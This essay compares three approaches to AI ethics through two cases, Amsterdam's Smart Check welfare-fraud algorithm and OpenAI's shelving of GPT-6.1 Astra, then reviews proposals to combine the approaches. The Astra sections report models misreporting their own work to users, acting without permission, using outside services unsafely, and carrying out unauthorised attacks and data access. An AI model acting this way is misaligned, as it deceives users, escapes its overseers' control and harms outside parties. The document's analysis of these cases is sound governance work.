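Someone concerned with compliance would have checked that the city had done its assessments, chosen a measure and tested Smart Check against it. They would then have recommended a pilot, which the city ran. The pilot was worth doing because a correction that had worked in tests failed on real applicants, and the city could hardly have learned this any other way.

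This person would have missed what the city did not measure. The city's bias analysis ignored whether applicants had children, and the journalists found that the program wrongly flagged parents more often. De Zwart also warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfairness to migrant women. Averages cause the same problem in impact ratios. Paperwork can also go out of date. The Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness* and last changed in September 2025, marks the program as out of use. It still lists more equal treatment and better detection among the program's advantages, although the pilot found neither.

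Someone who puts long-term risk first would have had little to say, because Amsterdam's program for flagging welfare applications did not threaten humanity's survival. Some habits of that approach would still have helped. One is to run the first tests where mistakes can do no damage. Amsterdam did this at first, when experts rechecked the flagged applications and the applicants faced no consequences. In the pilot, however, a wrongful flag could lead to a real investigation. Another habit is to ask which harms from such an investigation the city could not reverse. The city can send a late payment, but that may not undo the debts someone ran up while waiting.

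### What happened at OpenAI

Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had become worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) carried Reuters' account of the story. OpenAI confirmed its decision to shelve the model the same day, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

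A threshold can settle a dispute within a company over whether to launch a model. Staff may never agree on how dangerous the model is, but they can agree on a test in advance and accept the result. However, outsiders can't tell from the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was, or whether OpenAI set it before seeing the scores.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is an especially unreliable standard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model exceeds its permissions in 6% of tasks. It looks bad if the last model's rate was 4% and good if it was 8%, although users face the same danger either way. The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was already on the market and had a poor record. On the day the news broke, the UK AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In *Scrapping Astra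 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) cites these results as a reminder that the models already in use carry risks. A decision about the next model does not reduce those risks.

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. The company had repeatedly failed to contain its agents. When some of them got into Australian government medical data, OpenAI apparently took weeks to tell officials. Any developer also has a financial reason to sell the best model available, and after the announcement some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI gave up a launch just before its developer conference, when investors were already reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, so the decision was probably not a publicity stunt. But a model that misreports its own work is also a bad product, so the company may have been protecting its business as well as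 the public.

Very few people could have contested the decision. A customer who wanted the better model could complain or buy from a rival. If OpenAI had launched, the owner of a website that the model later attacked would have had no say beforehand and might not have known there was anything to object to.

Tests of whether a model is honest with users and stays within its permissions mainly protect users. They also protect outsiders to some extent, since a model that asks before using an outside service is less likely to attack one. They do not protect anyone from what a user permits. A welfare office could authorise an honest, obedient model to do everything Smart Check did, and the model could pass both tests while flagging the wrong people.

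### Three judgements of GPT-6.1 Astra

Someone who puts long-term risk first would have told OpenAI to hold the model back. They would then have asked about the model's use inside the company, because of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model of this kind before employees use it. They would also have asked how OpenAI would remove the faults, because the company planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. They would probably have paid less attention to the harm an obedient model can do, or to what users lost when a more useful model disappeared.

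A compliance specialist would have asked for a pass mark written and dated before the tests, and for GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same tests. If that older model also fell short, consistency would require OpenAI to restrict or withdraw it. That would be expensive, but a written standard would make it harder to ignore the inconsistency of leaving it unrestricted. But like any checklist, this approach would have missed misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for.

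Someone taking the power-focused approach would have agreed with Jackson that a public body should decide, and would have wanted people at risk from the model to be heard. But they would have had trouble advising that body on what to decide, because knowing that OpenAI has too much power is not enough to judge whether this model was safe to release.

### The two cases on the five tests

The table shows how each approach's advice scores on the five tests of a basis for practice. The scores apply only to these two cases. They are judgements, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower. A dash means that the long-term approach offered no advice for Amsterdam definite enough to obey, check or correct.

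| Test | Case | Long-term | Compliance-based | Power-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Can people tell what to do? | Smart Check | Poor | Good: test for bias, then run a pilot | Good: do not build it |
| | Astra | Good: hold it back | Fair: apply the pass mark, if there is one | Poor: settles who should decide, but not what |
| 2. Which harms can they see? | Smart Check | Poor | Fair: bias by sex and nationality, but not against parents | Good: unfair flags and greater distrust |
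| | Astra | Good: deception and overreach | Fair: whatever the tests cover | Fair: harm from uses that the owner permits |
| 3. Does it bind when obeying is costly? | Smart Check | – | Fair: bad results ended the project, but an official could have continued | Poor: the city overrode the council |
| | Astra | Fair: OpenAI gave up a launch by choice | Fair: OpenAI applied a standard of its own | Poor: outsiders had no vote |
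| 4. Can outsiders check it? | Smart Check | – | Good: journalists examined the model and its results | Fair: they can check the fraud rate, but proportion is a judgement |
| | Astra | Fair: a public institute had tested the predecessor | Poor: the decisive tests were OpenAI's own | Good: it is clear who decided |
| 5. Can its users correct mistakes? | Smart Check | – | Good: the pilot exposed a failed correction | Fair: the council improved the design, but better results might not have changed its view |
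| | Astra | Fair: OpenAI can retrain and test again | Fair: it can also revise the tests | Poor: outsiders had no appeal |

Amsterdam's compliance score on the fourth test is due in large part to the city's openness. European law prevented officials from handing over individual applicants' data, so Lighthouse Reports wrote tests, and the city ran them on the real data and sent the journalists the totals. The journalists had to trust the city to report these honestly, but the method could let outsiders examine other public programs without exposing private records. A developer could offer a similar arrangement for its safety tests.

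The Smart Check case favours the power-focused approach on the decision to begin, because the council identified the risk of discrimination before the city had run its first bias test and asked whether recipients needed the program at all. It favours the compliance-based approach on the decision to stop, because the pilot's measurements persuaded an official whom the council had not. In the Astra case, the concerns of the long-term approach determined what was worth testing, while critics of power better explained what was wrong with how OpenAI decided.

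Neither case can show which approach would do best overall. Both ended in a refusal, so they make caution look good and show little about what people lose when someone refuses a system that would have helped them. Nobody can know what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done after release. The cases also can't show how to divide attention between the approaches, because that depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much weight to give to people who are badly off now.

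### Attempts to combine the approaches

In 2022 the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff proposed starting with the character of AI developers. He argued that principles tell developers what to aim for but don't motivate them to pursue it. He reduced the usual principles to four basic virtues: justice, honesty, responsibility and care. He added two more that help people act on the first four. Prudence includes noticing the biases and group pressures that distort one's own judgement, and fortitude is the courage to speak up despite them. A developer with these virtues could care about both a wrongly accused applicant and a distant catastrophe without a separate theory for each.

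Prudence might have helped in Amsterdam. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that he "got a good feeling" from the consultations and tests. A more suspicious manager might have paid more attention to the split between the experts, who approved, and the representatives of the people under scrutiny, who objected. But better character among the developers would not have given the Participation Council a vote. Hagendorff did not test whether cultivating these virtues, as he proposes, changes what companies build. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed already cared but lacked authority.

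In their 3D model, published in 2025, the philosophers Brian Ball and Alice Helliwell rely instead on two questions for each stage of a project.

1. Design: what are we building, and should we build it?
2. Development: how should we build it, and why in that way?
3. Deployment: where can people ethically use it, and whom will it affect?

Ball and Helliwell's example is Microsoft's Recall feature, which took a screenshot every few seconds to help users find past work, and kept the information in an unencrypted database. A team using the model might have written at the first stage that it should build Recall only with robust security. Anyone who later approved the product without that security would have had to explain why they ignored the warning. They also hope that regular decision points will make it easier to abandon a project after people have put years into it.

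The 3D model requires a project's team to consider whether to build, which is a power-focused question, and to record its answer, as in a compliance-based approach. Its weakness is that the project's own team answers the question, and a team that wants to build something can usually find a reason to. The model also places the question of whether affected people have had a say in the design under deployment, which is late, though Ball and Helliwell expect teams to look ahead. They accept that the model needs support from company rules, education and law, and call its benefits hypothetical because nobody has tested it yet.

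The newest of these proposals, *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026), describes three-hour training sessions in which small groups study a realistic case, such as a robot taxi that blocks an ambulance, with a deliberately incomplete checklist to prompt debate. Participants use the checklist to find ethical problems, link the most serious ones to standard requirements such as privacy or fairness, and choose up to eight practical measures from a long list. If time allows, they discuss where the measures conflict. The limit matters because people in the role of reviewers tended to ask for dozens of measures, and so avoided deciding what was most urgent.

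Eleven pilot sessions in 2026 involved 432 people, including 298 students. Only 15 people attended the session for working AI researchers and engineers. Lawyers tended to begin with privacy and discrimination, and many engineers with technical robustness, which is a good reason to train them together. Prégent and Grinbaum did not measure what participants learned, and they leave to future research whether the training improves the design of real systems.

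The exercise also tends to favour building a system over abandoning it. Its main task is to find practicable changes to the system, and trainers are warned about beginners who conclude too quickly that a risk of bias rules a system out. Participants may still recommend abandoning a project if they explain why the available measures would not be enough. That requirement is reasonable in a classroom, but in Amsterdam it would have put the burden of proof on the welfare recipients rather than on the city, which was proposing to experiment on them.

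None of the three proposals therefore comes with evidence that it changes decisions. Smart Check provides some evidence that parts of them can. Consultation changed which facts the program used, the developers retrained it because of a bias test, and the pilot led an official to end it. In each case, someone with authority over the project acted on what they had learned.

### A possible order of use

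The two cases suggest an order in which an organisation could draw on the approaches.

1. Should anyone build this? Ask the people whom the system will affect, and compare it with alternatives that may not need AI. Amsterdam might then have considered spending the money on more staff to meet applicants in person, as a city council member later suggested.
2. What could go wrong that nobody could put right? The answer determines how much testing and isolation the system needs before it meets real people or real networks.
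3. Which requirements apply? Choose the measures and the pass marks before seeing any results, include the law's demands, and record the reasons.
4. Who can stop it? Name a person or body outside the project team, and specify what they may see and how fast they can act.

Amsterdam dropped Smart Check after four years of work, and asking first whether to build it might have saved most of that effort. With a new AI model, developers can give only a provisional answer to that question at first, because they often don't learn what a model can do until they have trained it. They should therefore ask again before each new use.

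The strongest objection to this order is that the other questions depend on the last one. The Participation Council answered the first question in March 2022, but the project continued because the council had no power to stop it. OpenAI chose its own tests, judged the results and made the decision. A developer determined to go ahead can answer all four questions sensibly, file the answers and proceed.

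An organisation could meet part of this objection by deciding, before any work begins, who can stop a project. Amsterdam could have promised its elected city council a vote on the pilot, instead of informing members in the month it was due to start. That would have given the program's opponents a real chance of stopping it without giving an advisory committee a veto. Finding such a body is much harder for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which could affect people in many countries. The governments that might act for those people also have their own reasons to want powerful AI.
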